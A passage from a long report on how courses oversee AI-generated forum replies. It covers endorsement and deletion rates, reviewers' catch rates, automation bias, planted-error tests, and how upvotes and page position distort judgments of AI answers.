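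The savings in labour were modest because only the replies endorsed unchanged required no writing. If the instructor replaced every deleted reply with a new answer, nearly three-quarters of the questions still needed some writing. However, the instructor found that the replies with comments provided a useful baseline, which left more time for the deeper point.

The researchers also changed the system during the semester to make its replies better suited to teaching. They added software that sorted questions by type, such as requests for hints or for a check of an answer, and gave the model a separate prompt for each type. The published percentages combine replies from before and after the change, so readers can't tell from them whether the change worked.

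The deletion rate of a 14-billion-parameter model isn't a good guide to that of the strongest current models either. In the programming test by Van Mullem and colleagues, 59 percent of the answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 3 or higher out of 5, compared with 82 percent from the newer Gemini 3 Flash. Gemma 27B, which has almost twice as many parameters as the Lausanne model, scored lowest of all the Google models they tested. Today's best models can easily do first-year calculus and would make far fewer mathematical errors. They may have less of an advantage in suiting their answers to the course, because strong models also over-explain and give away solutions, and they lack what the instructor said in lectures unless someone provides it. With such a model, the Lausanne deletion rate would probably have fallen, but by less than the error rate.

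### Why the share of endorsed replies is not an accuracy rate

CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, tried the same design in 2023 with GPT-4, now an old model. Its assistant, the CS50 Duck, answered new question threads that students posted in certain categories of the Ed forum.

In one of two measurements reported in *Teaching CS50 with AI*, by Liu, Zenke and colleagues, a senior member of staff from outside the development team reviewed all 64 of the Duck's forum answers from the summer course. Of the 25 answers about course content, 22 were correct (88 percent), as were 30 of the 39 about administrative matters (77 percent). The researchers attribute the lower administrative score to changes in the syllabus since GPT-4's training. The Duck searched lecture captions for facts, and these would not have helped much with deadlines. With so few answers, the gap could also be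 due to chance.

In the autumn the Duck posted 180 answers, and staff endorsed only 70 of them, or 39 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that this rate understates the Duck's accuracy. Students were asking far fewer questions on the forum by then, and the researchers wonder whether they took the easier ones to the Duck's private chat and brought only the harder ones to Ed. But if so, the Duck's forum answers may really have become less accurate, and the shift would not mean that staff were leaving correct answers unendorsed.

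There is a simpler reason to distrust the 39 percent, which is that it counts clicks on a button:

share endorsed = share that staff read × share of those they judge good × share of the good ones they endorse

If the staff read 60 percent of the replies, judged 81 percent of those good (the Duck's overall accuracy in the summer) and clicked the button for 80 percent of the good ones, they would endorse 39 percent of all replies (0.60 × 0.81 × 0.80). They would also endorse 39 percent if they read every reply and endorsed every good one, but only 39 percent were good. In the second case, the Duck would be wrong three times as often.

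When a reply has no endorsement, any of these things may have happened:

- No facilitator has opened the thread.
- A facilitator read the reply, agreed with it and moved on without the extra click.
- A facilitator wasn't sure and left it for a colleague.
- The reply was correct, but a facilitator preferred to write a separate answer.
- The asker had already solved the problem, so nobody saw any point in checking.
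- A facilitator found a fault and dealt with it in a comment.

Only the last of these is clear evidence against the reply. Deletions can also distort the endorsement rate. If 70 of 180 replies were endorsed and staff deleted 40 of the others, dropping the deleted replies from the count would raise the rate from 39 to 50 percent without any improvement in the answers.

A test at the University of Pennsylvania gives direct evidence that staff pass over correct replies. *A Step Towards Adaptive Online Learning*, by Liu, Pankiewicz and colleagues, describes the use of JeepyTA, a forum assistant running on GPT-3.5, in a graduate course in autumn 2023. In that first semester, staff approved replies before publication. The software emailed them about each reply, so they were less likely to overlook one than on an ordinary forum, but they approved only 22 of the 89 replies to real questions. Some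 of the other 67 failed because JeepyTA could not open a link or an image. Others were accurate but so wordy that writing a new answer was quicker than trimming them. In some cases staff wrote their own answer even though the reply was correct, perhaps because they wanted a different emphasis.

The Lausanne record is easier to interpret because the instructor had to choose an action for every reply, so an unmarked reply is one the instructor hasn't reviewed yet. Other courses could remove much of the ambiguity by giving staff a private button for "read, no change needed".

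### What the delay costs

The harm done by a wrong reply depends partly on how many people read it before the check. A simple estimate of this exposure is:

wrong readings per day = replies per day × share that are wrong × readers before the check

If a forum gets 10 AI replies a day, one in ten is wrong, and 15 learners read each reply before a facilitator checks it, then learners read a wrong answer 15 times a day (10 × 0.1 × 15), or nearly 1,500 times in a 14-week course. Reviewing replies before publication would prevent this only when the facilitator catches the error.

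The numbers of replies and errors in this example are close to those in Lausanne, where there were 8.65 questions a day and 13 percent of replies were incorrect. With the same 15 readers per reply, people would read incorrect replies about 17 times a day. If every reply the instructor deleted counts as bad, that rises to 58 times a day.

Faster checking helps. If the 15 readers arrived evenly over 24 hours, a check after four hours would cut the readings of wrong replies from 15 a day to 2.5. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because even a prompt check will often come too late for the asker, who is likely to read the reply within minutes and is also the person most likely to act on it.

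Readers who spot a mistake can shorten the delay by reporting it. Open edX alerts moderators to reported responses, according to its *Notifications for learning activity*. But the graders in Lausanne found that the model's errors were typically subtle, and 39 percent of students surveyed there said they trusted the replies enough not to check them every time.

Publishing at once can also get correct answers to learners sooner. In the example, learners read nine correct replies a day before any check, for a total of 135 readings. Publishing first is worthwhile if the harm from reading a wrong answer is less than nine times the benefit of reading a correct one early. An early answer helps a lot when a student is stuck on Saturday night with homework due on Sunday, but a wrong exam date could easily do more than nine times as much harm as a quick hint does good.

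The benefit also depends on how long learners would otherwise wait. At Pennsylvania, staff took 38 minutes on average to approve the JeepyTA replies they accepted, so publishing those replies at once would have saved students only about that long. The saving could be a whole weekend in a course where staff don't check the forum until Monday.

### Whether a correction reaches earlier readers

When a facilitator corrects a reply, the correction protects later readers, but whether earlier readers learn of it depends largely on the platform's notifications. According to Open edX's *Staying Updated with Notifications*, the asker and learners who follow the post are notified of new responses and comments, and the asker is also notified when a response is endorsed. The default email is a daily summary, which can extend the delay by up to a day.

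A learner who reads the AI reply and leaves without following the thread is in neither group. Of the 15 readers in the example, a correcting comment might therefore alert only the asker and a few followers. The others will see it only if they return to the thread, which they have little reason to do if they believe they already have the answer.

Edits and deletions are even easier to miss. A learner who returns to an edited reply may not notice the change, and one who returns to a deleted reply learns only that it is gone. Even if the instructor has posted a new answer, the learner still has to work out which part of the old one was wrong, so the new answer should identify any real error in the original.

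This matters less for most of the Lausanne deletions. A student who read an overcomplicated but correct explanation may have wasted some time, but has nothing false to unlearn. For a wrong deadline or a mistake in the exam instructions, a comment on the thread is not enough. On Ed, staff can post an announcement to all participants and can choose to email it too, according to NYU Steinhardt's *Discussion/Q&A*. That would also reach students who read the reply and never returned to the thread.

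### Holding back only some replies

A course can also publish some AI replies at once and hold others for approval. JeepyTA has moved towards this mix since its first semester. Staff can now choose the setting for each forum category and change it at any time, according to OECD's *Generative AI as a teaching assistant* (2026). Separate models have also set this automatically for individual replies. By spring 2025, JeepyTA had run in 14 courses at three American institutions. Teaching assistants still approve every reply that Jean, another Pennsylvania assistant, posts on Ed, according to Penn Engineering Online.

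In CS50, the Duck did worse on administrative questions, which is a reason for caution about publishing answers on logistics at once while holding back answers on course content. A student can run suggested code to see whether it works, but can check a deadline only by looking it up, which the student was trying to avoid by asking the forum. Dividing the answers this way makes more sense if the model has a current syllabus and reliably refers students to staff when the syllabus doesn't contain the answer. JeepyTA's designers intend it to work this way, drawing logistics answers only from details that instructors have supplied.

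A course could also choose by timing, holding AI replies on weekdays, when staff can approve them within the hour, and publishing them at once on Saturday night. Staff would then need to check the weekend replies first thing on Monday, starting with the threads that the most students have opened.

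## How reliably human reviewers catch mistakes

Whether a course checks AI replies before or after publication, the check works only if the facilitator recognises wrong replies. The catch rate is the share of wrong replies that a reviewer recognises as wrong, out of those they read. A facilitator who reads 20 wrong replies and spots 12 has a catch rate of 60 percent. The other eight, which the facilitator read but let through, are false approvals.

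Courses seldom know their catch rate, since nobody keeps a list of the errors that nobody noticed. They usually do know how many drafts the reviewers approved. Facilitators approved about three-quarters of FaciHub's drafts, for instance, and the Auckland instructor made fewer than ten changes to over half of AIDA's. Figures like these can mean good drafts or careless review. Suppose that two courses each produce 100 drafts:

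| | Course A | Course B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong drafts the reviewer stops | 10 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 33% |
| Drafts approved | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong replies that learners receive | 0 | 20 |

Both courses would report an approval rate of 90 percent.

### Planted errors and second readers

One way to tell these courses apart is to plant errors. Someone puts realistic mistakes into a few correct drafts, adds the drafts to the review queue, and counts how many the reviewers stop. These seeded errors give the catch rate directly because the person who planted them knows where they are. That person also has to withdraw any flawed drafts that the reviewers approve, so the method suits review before publication. A course that posts replies immediately would have to use a practice queue.

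Mistakes planted to test reviewers should resemble those the model makes, since spotting a wrong room number takes different skills from spotting a flaw in a proof. Small tests are also imprecise. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted mistakes, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 30 to 70 percent.

*EduPanel* (2026) reports a test on a related task, in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 percent of the ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They caught 29 percent of those off by two points and 55 percent of those off by four. They also objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. Because most forum replies are right, reviewers with the same false-alarm rate would object to many correct replies. If ten of 100 replies were wrong, reviewers with these rates would stop four or five of the wrong replies and nine of the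 correct ones.

A second person can instead review the same replies without seeing the first person's decisions. Suppose that in a batch of 200 replies Ana finds 12 errors, Ben finds 15, and nine are on both lists. Ben's 15 can serve as a test for Ana. She found nine of them, which suggests a catch rate of 60 percent. By the same reasoning, Ben's is nine out of 12, or 75 percent. If Ana's 12 errors are 60 percent of the total, the batch contains about 20. Together they found 18 (12 + 15 − 9), so about two got past both of them.

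This calculation assumes that Ana and Ben miss errors independently. But some errors are hard for everyone, and those that both readers miss are never recorded, so the method tends to overestimate catch rates. The readers also have to agree on what counts as an error. The calculus instructors in Lausanne agreed far more often on correctness than on relevance, so a second reader is a much better check on facts than on how well an answer fits the teaching.

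### Why reviewers let errors through

A common explanation for false approvals is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have found it in fields such as aviation, where people overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. Some people miss signs of an error, and others consider the system's judgment better than their own. A general preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias.

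AI replies show few signs of error because a model can write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, whereas a teaching assistant who is unsure will often hedge. A reviewer who treats good prose as a sign of a good answer will therefore approve nearly everything. Time pressure makes this shortcut more tempting.

Errors are also rare enough for reviewers to stop expecting them. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports that about 7 percent of 2,389 pieces of GPT-4 feedback on statistics exercises contained errors, even though lecturers had supplied the correct answers. If a model errs once in 100 replies, a forum with ten replies a day would see one error every ten days, and it is hard to stay alert for errors that rare. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, although learners will usually still be better off. For example, if the error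 rate drops from 10 to 2 percent and the share caught drops from 60 to 30 percent, reviewers wrongly approve 1.4 of every 100 drafts instead of 4.

Some reviewers know less about the question than the model does. Suppose a teaching assistant (TA) would answer 80 percent of a course's questions correctly and the model 95 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. In 100 questions, the TA will be right and the model wrong about four times (0.80 × 5), and the reverse will happen about 19 times (0.20 × 95). A TA who defers to the model whenever they disagree will therefore usually be right to do so, but will never catch the model's mistakes. The TA can instead settle disagreements with evidence that depends on neither opinion, such as by running the code or checking the syllabus.

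The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found evidence of automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online crowd workers, who had little reason to take care over tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and three other studies of experts working in their own field found much weaker evidence. This suggests that facilitators who know their course should be less prone to automation bias than the crowd workers were.

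### Doctors checking drafted messages

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients missed most of the errors, even though they were experts doing their own job. In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani describe how their team gave 20 primary care doctors 18 drafts, four of which contained errors: one had a typo in the name of a medication, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one failed to convey the urgency of a possible blood clot, and one attributed a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency, to a stomach bug.

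In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts they reviewed. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one caught all four. In a survey afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the drafts and 75 percent thought them safe to use.

Between 35 and 45 percent of these doctors submitted each faulty draft without any edits, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error. An edit therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer checked the facts.

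A forum reviewer has a similar task, since they also read a question and a fluent draft and decide what to send. The outdated vaccination advice resembles a forum answer that gives last year's deadline, and the missed emergency resembles a reply that fixes a student's syntax but overlooks that the whole approach is wrong. According to *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, such omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

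The catch rate applies less well to course forums. It is based on four errors, and four different ones might have given a much higher or lower figure. Errors were also more frequent than on most forums, at 22 percent of drafts, and the researchers suspect that the good drafts still dulled the doctors' attention. With rarer errors, forum reviewers might do worse. They might also do better, because no real patient depended on the study's messages and a facilitator can often run the code or look up the date. One-third is therefore a poor forecast for any particular course, but it is a good reason not to assume a catch rate near 100 percent.

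Reviewers can also do very well. *For the record* cites a case in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. Errors were common enough for reviewers to expect them, and a clinician who was present probably remembers what the note should say. Forum reviewers are in a similar position on questions about their own course's rules, but seldom on questions about an unfamiliar bug. For harder cases, Biro and Ratwani suggest that software highlight the critical parts of a draft, such as medication names. On a forum, these parts might be dates, formulas and commands.

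### Adding to a draft without correcting it

Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility Study of Augmenting Teaching Assistants with AI for CS1 Programming Feedback*, tested teaching assistants as reviewers during a graded three-hour lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, in which 185 students wrote programs in C. Students whose code failed a test could click a button for help. On the harder of two questions, some requests went to assistants who wrote their own comments, and others went to assistants who received comments drafted by GPT-4 Turbo and could approve, edit, delete or add to them.

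Across the whole lab, 8.7 percent of the AI's responses contained hallucinations, meaning feedback that was both wrong and misleading. The assistants never deleted the AI's text, and only one of them edited it, but they added their own comments to about 83 percent of responses. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that some assistants relied too heavily on the drafts, and that human review is unlikely to eliminate all hallucinations.

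The researchers did not track what the assistants read, so we can't tell whether any assistant forwarded a draft unread. An added comment suggests that the assistant had at least looked at the student's program. About four responses had no added comment, but a careful assistant with nothing to add would also have sent the draft without one.

The sample is too small to estimate how often reviewers catch mistakes. Assistants received drafts for only 22 requests, so at the overall hallucination rate, about two of those drafts would have contained a hallucination. Reviewers who catch half of all errors would miss both a quarter of the time.

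The habit of adding to a draft instead of correcting it is better documented. The instructor in Lausanne also found adding easier, but it leaves any error in front of the student and lengthens an already long response. The AI's feedback averaged 129 words per program, compared with 13 from the assistants who worked without it. Students whose assistants received the more direct of two draft styles needed significantly more attempts at the problem than students whose assistants had no AI, but Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the assistants without AI sometimes gave the answer away.

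### Supervising every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) provides a much larger record of supervised drafts, from a randomised trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a question wrong on Eedi, a maths platform, it opened a chat and randomly assigned it either to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model specialised for teaching, under a tutor's supervision. The 17 tutors, all experienced teachers, had to revise each of LearnLM's messages until they would be satisfied to send it as their own.

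Tutors sent 74.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4 percent if edits of one or two characters count as no change. They edited most often for pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. After the trial, tutors reviewed the edited drafts and found five factual errors, which the team reports as 0.1 percent of all drafts.

That figure is a minimum, because the review covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. Nobody rechecked the 2,691 that went out unchanged, where any unnoticed errors would most likely be. If 1 percent of those were wrong, 27 errors reached pupils uncounted. The five known errors can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because they all come from drafts that a tutor had changed. A second reading of 300 randomly chosen approved drafts would have helped a great deal. If it turned up no errors, the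 true error rate would very probably be below about 1 percent.

One of the five errors also shows how little the size of an edit reveals. The draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. The 76.4 percent includes both this draft and drafts from which a tutor only deleted an emoji.

The pupils learned at least as much from supervised LearnLM as from human tutors:

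| Pupils who | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected their mistake at the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point lead over human tutors in the last row is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

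These results make it unlikely that serious errors were common in the messages pupils received. But no group received LearnLM's messages unsupervised, so the trial doesn't show how much the tutors contributed and how much the model did. The University of Michigan's *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential* describes a trial with the same limitation. That trial, with 354 economics students, compared AI-drafted essay feedback that teaching assistants had reviewed with feedback they had written alone.

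Forum replies are also harder to check than LearnLM's messages, which were usually a line or two about a multiple-choice question. The platform had already given the model an explanation of the pupil's likely misconception. Fourteen of the 17 tutors named supporting several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature, but facilitators who use AI this way will have less attention for each draft.

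### Three months of reviewing

Review quality also depends on whether people can keep reviewing for a whole semester. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors in a university statistics course for three months. Each tutor read anonymised logs of students' chats with an AI learning assistant and wrote feedback on its behaviour in at least five conversations a week. The researchers studied how the tutors experienced this work and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught.

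The workload was manageable, but tutors found the task repetitive, boring and tedious, and they missed contact with the students. They also couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. The researchers used it only once, in week nine, to revise the assistant's instructions, because the lecturer wanted to establish the feedback's quality first. The tutors had no clear standard to apply, and one realised that they had judged the same problem in opposite ways in two chats.

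In the same week, the researchers added several features to the tutors' interface. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They also liked receiving comments on their feedback and seeing the assistant's behaviour change, but wanted both more often. Tools for saving a conversation for later and sending a message to a student made less difference.

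A filter let tutors pick the chats that interested them, which made the work more stimulating. But a course can't reliably estimate its error rate from those chats alone, because they aren't a random sample and errors in dull chats may go unseen.

Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can supply the missing standard. Someone responsible for the course has to decide how the assistant should behave, and until then nobody can measure how well reviewers detect errors, because what counts as an error is undefined. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant, but Faas and colleagues warn that reviewers who take their idea of a good answer from the system may become less able to judge it independently. Three of the five tutors interviewed in the LearnLM trial likewise said that supervising LearnLM had taught them something about teaching, which may help their pupils but makes them less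 independent as reviewers.

### The answers people write themselves

Poor review of AI answers matters less if learners would otherwise get a hurried answer from a person. *Assessing Learner Facilitation in MOOC Forums* (2022) examines how teaching assistants helped learners in two massive open online courses, through interviews and an analysis of their posts. The assistants most often rushed to give direct answers instead of guiding learners to find their own, and did too little to encourage problem solving and collaboration.

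People also make factual errors. At Kanpur, the assistants who worked without AI had a precision (roughly, the share of their feedback that was right) of 88 percent, compared with 87 percent for the AI. One of the assistants' 17 responses contained a hallucination. On Dodona, about a third of the staff's answers fell below the acceptable score. Normally nobody reviews answers like these before learners read them.

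If the Kanpur rates held more widely, about 12 of every 100 human answers would be wrong, compared with about 13 of every 100 AI drafts. A reviewer with the doctors' catch rate would stop four of those 13, so learners would see nine wrong answers instead of the 12 from human answers. That advantage would disappear if reviewers deleted nothing, as the Kanpur assistants did. The comparison also doesn't account for a single model repeating the same mistake in many threads, whereas different assistants tend to make different mistakes.

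Reviewers' own habits matter most when they judge whether an answer suits the course's approach to teaching. A facilitator who routinely gives out solutions is unlikely to object when an AI reply does the same, however carefully they read the reply. To catch such replies, reviewers need a written rule about how much help an answer may give, and they need to be willing to apply it to their own answers too.

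## What upvotes measure

People can upvote an AI reply without checking it. They may like how clearly it is written, or it may just be the first answer on the page. Upvotes look like an easy way to get more people checking AI replies because a course forum has many more readers than staff and a vote takes a second.

### A forum where the AI answers first

AWS re:Post is a public forum for users of Amazon's cloud services, not a course forum, but its readers can vote on AI replies as soon as they appear. AWS (2024) launched its re:Post Agent to respond first to questions there. According to AWS re:Post's *How do I trigger the re:Post Agent to answer my question*, the Agent replies within seconds, though it may skip questions about security and those it doesn't have enough information to answer. Readers can then upvote, downvote or flag the reply, the asker can accept it, and community experts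 can review and edit it.

Members earn reputation points for taking part, and those with 1,000 points can become experts. AWS's *Frequently asked questions* lists the main awards:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses your answer | +10 |
| The asker accepts your answer | +10 |
| You are the first expert to review an answer | +5 (+2 if an expert wrote it) |
| A reader upvotes your question or answer | +1 |
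| A reader downvotes your answer | −1 |
| You downvote a question or answer | −1 |

Readers lose a point for downvoting a wrong reply but nothing for upvoting it. This small penalty probably discourages spiteful voting, but it also tilts the count towards approval. Only the first expert to review a reply earns points, so experts have a reason to review quickly but earn nothing for a second, independent reading.

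AWS's announcement and help pages give no figures for how often the Agent's replies are right or how often experts endorse them. The threads are public, so an outside expert could estimate the replies' accuracy by grading a few hundred chosen at random.

The thread that explains the Agent shows how marks on an answer can mislead. The question is how to trigger the Agent in re:Post Private, the version that companies run for their own communities. The only answer, which has an upvote, an acceptance and an expert's review, says that no special action is needed. But someone later added a note to the question, saying that an administrator may have to switch the Agent on in re:Post Private. The answer may have been adequate before that edit. It still has all three marks, and an administrator who relied on them would miss this step.

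### From votes to a ranking

The simplest way to rank answers is by net score (upvotes minus downvotes). Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, points out that this favours items with many votes. An item with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative ratings has a net score of 1,000, while one with 600 positive and 400 negative has only 200, although a larger share of people liked the second. Ranking by the share of positive votes can favour items with very few votes, since two upvotes and no downvotes (100 percent) beat 100 upvotes and one downvote (99 percent).

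Miller recommends a formula that the statistician Edwin B. Wilson worked out in 1927. It treats the votes so far as a sample of what all possible voters think, and calculates the low end of the range in which the true share of approval plausibly lies:

```
lower bound = [ p + z²/2n − z × √( (p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n ) ] / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here *p* is the share of votes that are positive, *n* is the number of votes, and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95 percent confidence level. If an answer has three upvotes and no downvotes, *p* is 1 and the formula simplifies to *n* / (*n* + *z*²), which is 3 / 6.84, or about 0.44. An answer with 40 upvotes and 5 downvotes gets about 0.77. It ranks higher even though five people downvoted it, because 45 votes are much stronger evidence than three. An answer with no downvotes would need 13 upvotes to overtake it.

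This caution about small samples can keep a wrong AI reply ranked above a correct answer. Suppose the AI reply has 40 upvotes and 5 downvotes by the time a teaching assistant posts the correct answer. Even if the correct answer's first three votes are all upvotes, it will still rank below the AI reply.

On forums where the only vote is a heart or a like, as on Ed and Open edX, the formula ranks answers in the same order as a plain upvote count, because without downvotes an answer with more upvotes always has a higher bound. Miller suggests dividing positive ratings by page views instead, since viewing something without rating it is also some evidence about its quality. If every reader counts as a vote, the formula gives 0.15 to a reply with 6 hearts from 20 readers and 0.03 to one with 12 hearts from 200.

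All these methods estimate how many people approve of an answer, and none of them can detect when those people are wrong. If 90 percent of a class would upvote a plausible but false explanation, its Wilson bound will be about 0.60 after ten votes and 0.83 after a hundred. The bound rises only because more votes make the estimate of the explanation's popularity more precise.

### When a majority is wiser than its members

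Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, trace the argument for trusting a crowd to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician who studied juries. Suppose voters judge an answer independently, and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is more than half, the majority is right more often than any one voter. Adding voters then makes the majority more reliable, but it makes the majority less reliable if each voter's chance is below half.

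If five people vote independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. That is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (34.6 percent), exactly four (25.9 percent) and all five (7.8 percent). If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 32 percent of the time. With 25 voters, the majority is right 85 percent of the time in the first case and 15 percent in the second.

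It is unclear which case describes novices reading a fluent wrong answer. Some of the closest evidence comes from *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), which tested the free version of ChatGPT on 517 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, which is now a very old model, and 52 percent of its answers contained incorrect information. When twelve programmers compared some of these answers with ones that people had written, they missed incorrect answers 39 percent of the time.

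This seems to put the programmers in Condorcet's favourable case, but they were trying much harder than most people who click on a heart. They knew they had to judge correctness, had a second answer for comparison, and all ran code from at least one answer. Even so, they often missed errors that they could have found only by running code or reading long documentation. Learners who are new to a topic and don't run any code could easily fall below 50 percent. Even the doctors who checked drafted messages to patients caught only about a third of the errors, and a majority vote of five people with that catch rate would catch about 21 percent.

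An average of 60 percent can also combine easy and hard errors. Suppose half of a model's wrong replies contain an obvious mistake that 90 percent of readers notice, and the other half contain a subtle one that 30 percent notice. A single reader catches 60 percent overall. A majority of five catches 99 percent of the obvious mistakes but only 16 percent of the subtle ones, or 58 percent overall, slightly less than a single reader. The extra voters help only with the obvious mistakes, which a single reader would probably have caught.

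Readers don't judge independently either, because they all see the same confident prose. Seven of Kabir and colleagues' 12 participants said they had believed wrong answers because the explanations seemed logical and insightful and the solutions were thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting errors in answers about it. If the same polished prose persuades every reader, five upvotes are little better evidence than one that an answer is correct.

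Still, the 12 programmers preferred the human answer 65 percent of the time, so a vote among them would usually have put it first. They also rated the human answers as more correct, concise and useful. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in the other 35 percent of cases, and it was wrong in 77 percent of those, though that figure is based on only about 20 choices.

Current models make far fewer programming errors, so the 52 percent figure is only of historical interest. The finding that capable people miss mistakes in fluent answers may still hold. As models improve, the obvious errors probably disappear first, so more of the remaining errors are the kind voters are bad at catching. A study of twelve programmers can't settle this, and repeating it with students and a current model would be much more informative.

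In Condorcet's model, everyone votes, but in a forum without downvotes, a learner who sees that a reply is wrong can only leave a comment or move on. If 30 people read a wrong reply, 20 might recognise the error and say nothing while the other 10 click the heart. The page would then show ten hearts, even though the majority was right.

### Early votes and the top of the page

Votes also affect later votes. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested this on a news site where users rate each other's comments. According to MIT News, the researchers randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Comments with an artificially positive rating were 32 percent more likely than untouched ones to get a positive rating from the next viewer, and their final ratings were 25 percent higher on average. Because the researchers chose the comments at random, quality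 could not explain the difference.

An artificially negative rating had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it. An undeserved upvote is therefore more likely to do lasting damage to a ranking than an undeserved downvote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the manipulated ratings attracted a different kind of voter and also seem to have changed people's opinions.

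This effect may be weaker on a course forum. On the news site, herding appeared in stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about IT or economics. Perhaps people rely less on others' opinions when a question has a checkable answer, though the experiment doesn't show why the topics differed. But learners may defer more than news readers do, since they come to the forum not knowing the answer.

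An answer's position on the page seems to affect readers' choices more reliably. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman paid people online to choose the best answer to questions from a forum for learners of English. One group saw answers ranked by scores that were presented as coming from earlier readers but were actually random. With eight answers, 68 percent of choices went to the top four, and with two answers, 58 percent went to the first. Without bias, both figures would have been 50 percent. When people saw only two answers and no scores, they slightly preferred the second, which the researchers could not explain. So in short threads like those on most course forums, the position bias may depend on readers seeing scores.

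The same researchers also studied a change that the Stack Exchange forums made in August 2009, when they began ordering answers with equal scores at random instead of from oldest to newest. On Stack Overflow, the older of two tied answers was up to 30 percent more likely to win a vote when it was always listed first than when the order was random. AI replies are nearly always the oldest answer in the thread, so a forum that breaks ties by age puts them at the top before anyone has judged them.

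In *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues looked for similar habits in 23 million votes across 250 Stack Exchange communities. Voters favoured answers that were higher on the page, made up more of the thread's words, or had already been accepted by the asker. Long answers may deserve their votes, but the preference for accepted answers is harder to explain by quality, because the same answer was more likely to attract votes after the asker accepted it than before. All three habits grew stronger as the number of answers increased.

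If voters favour length for its own sake, AI replies have another advantage. In the programming lab at Kanpur, the AI's feedback was about ten times as long as the assistants' own. Instructors in Lausanne treated such length as a fault, so votes and staff judgments of teaching fit could easily be opposed. A reply that gives the full solution to a graded exercise may receive the most upvotes in the course.

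Forums can reduce these biases fairly easily. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman suggest initially showing each reader the answers in a different random order, with the scores hidden, while still recording votes. Once enough votes have come in, the forum can rank the answers and display the totals. However, 42 percent of the Stack Exchange questions had only one answer. A course thread with nothing but an AI reply also has only one, so readers can't tell from its votes whether a better answer was possible.

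### Paying people to take part

Reputation points, like those on re:Post, are meant to get more people to contribute. *Should Your MOOC Forum Use a Reputation System?* (Coetzee et al., 2014) describes a field experiment with 1,101 participants on edX, in which students earned points for useful posts. Questions got more responses, and faster ones, but the points had no significant effect on grades, retention or students' sense of community.

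More responses could help with oversight of AI replies, since each one gives somebody another chance to notice a mistake. But none of these outcomes measures whether the responses were right. Faster responses are also less useful on a forum where an AI has already answered within seconds.

In a field experiment on another MOOC forum, Howley, Tomar and colleagues (2015) found that upvoting and downvoting made students less likely to seek help, though badges for people who gave help offset this (*Alleviating the Negative Effect of Up and Downvoting on Help Seeking*). A course that adds downvotes to expose bad AI replies may therefore get fewer questions. A "this seems wrong" button that sends reports only to staff would collect the same warnings with less risk of embarrassing anyone.

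Upvotes matter more if forum activity counts towards grades. Bihani and Paepcke report in *QuanTyler* that instructors in at least some universities base 1 to 25 percent of the grade on it, and that some students have copied classmates' posts to fool automated counters. Their system for assigning credit relies partly on upvotes and instructors' endorsements, and one of its measures adds the two together. The total may be reasonable for rewarding participation, but it is hard to use as evidence about an AI reply because ten upvotes from beginners would look the same as ten endorsements from staff. Friends could also upvote each other's posts to raise their grades.

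### Courses with too few votes

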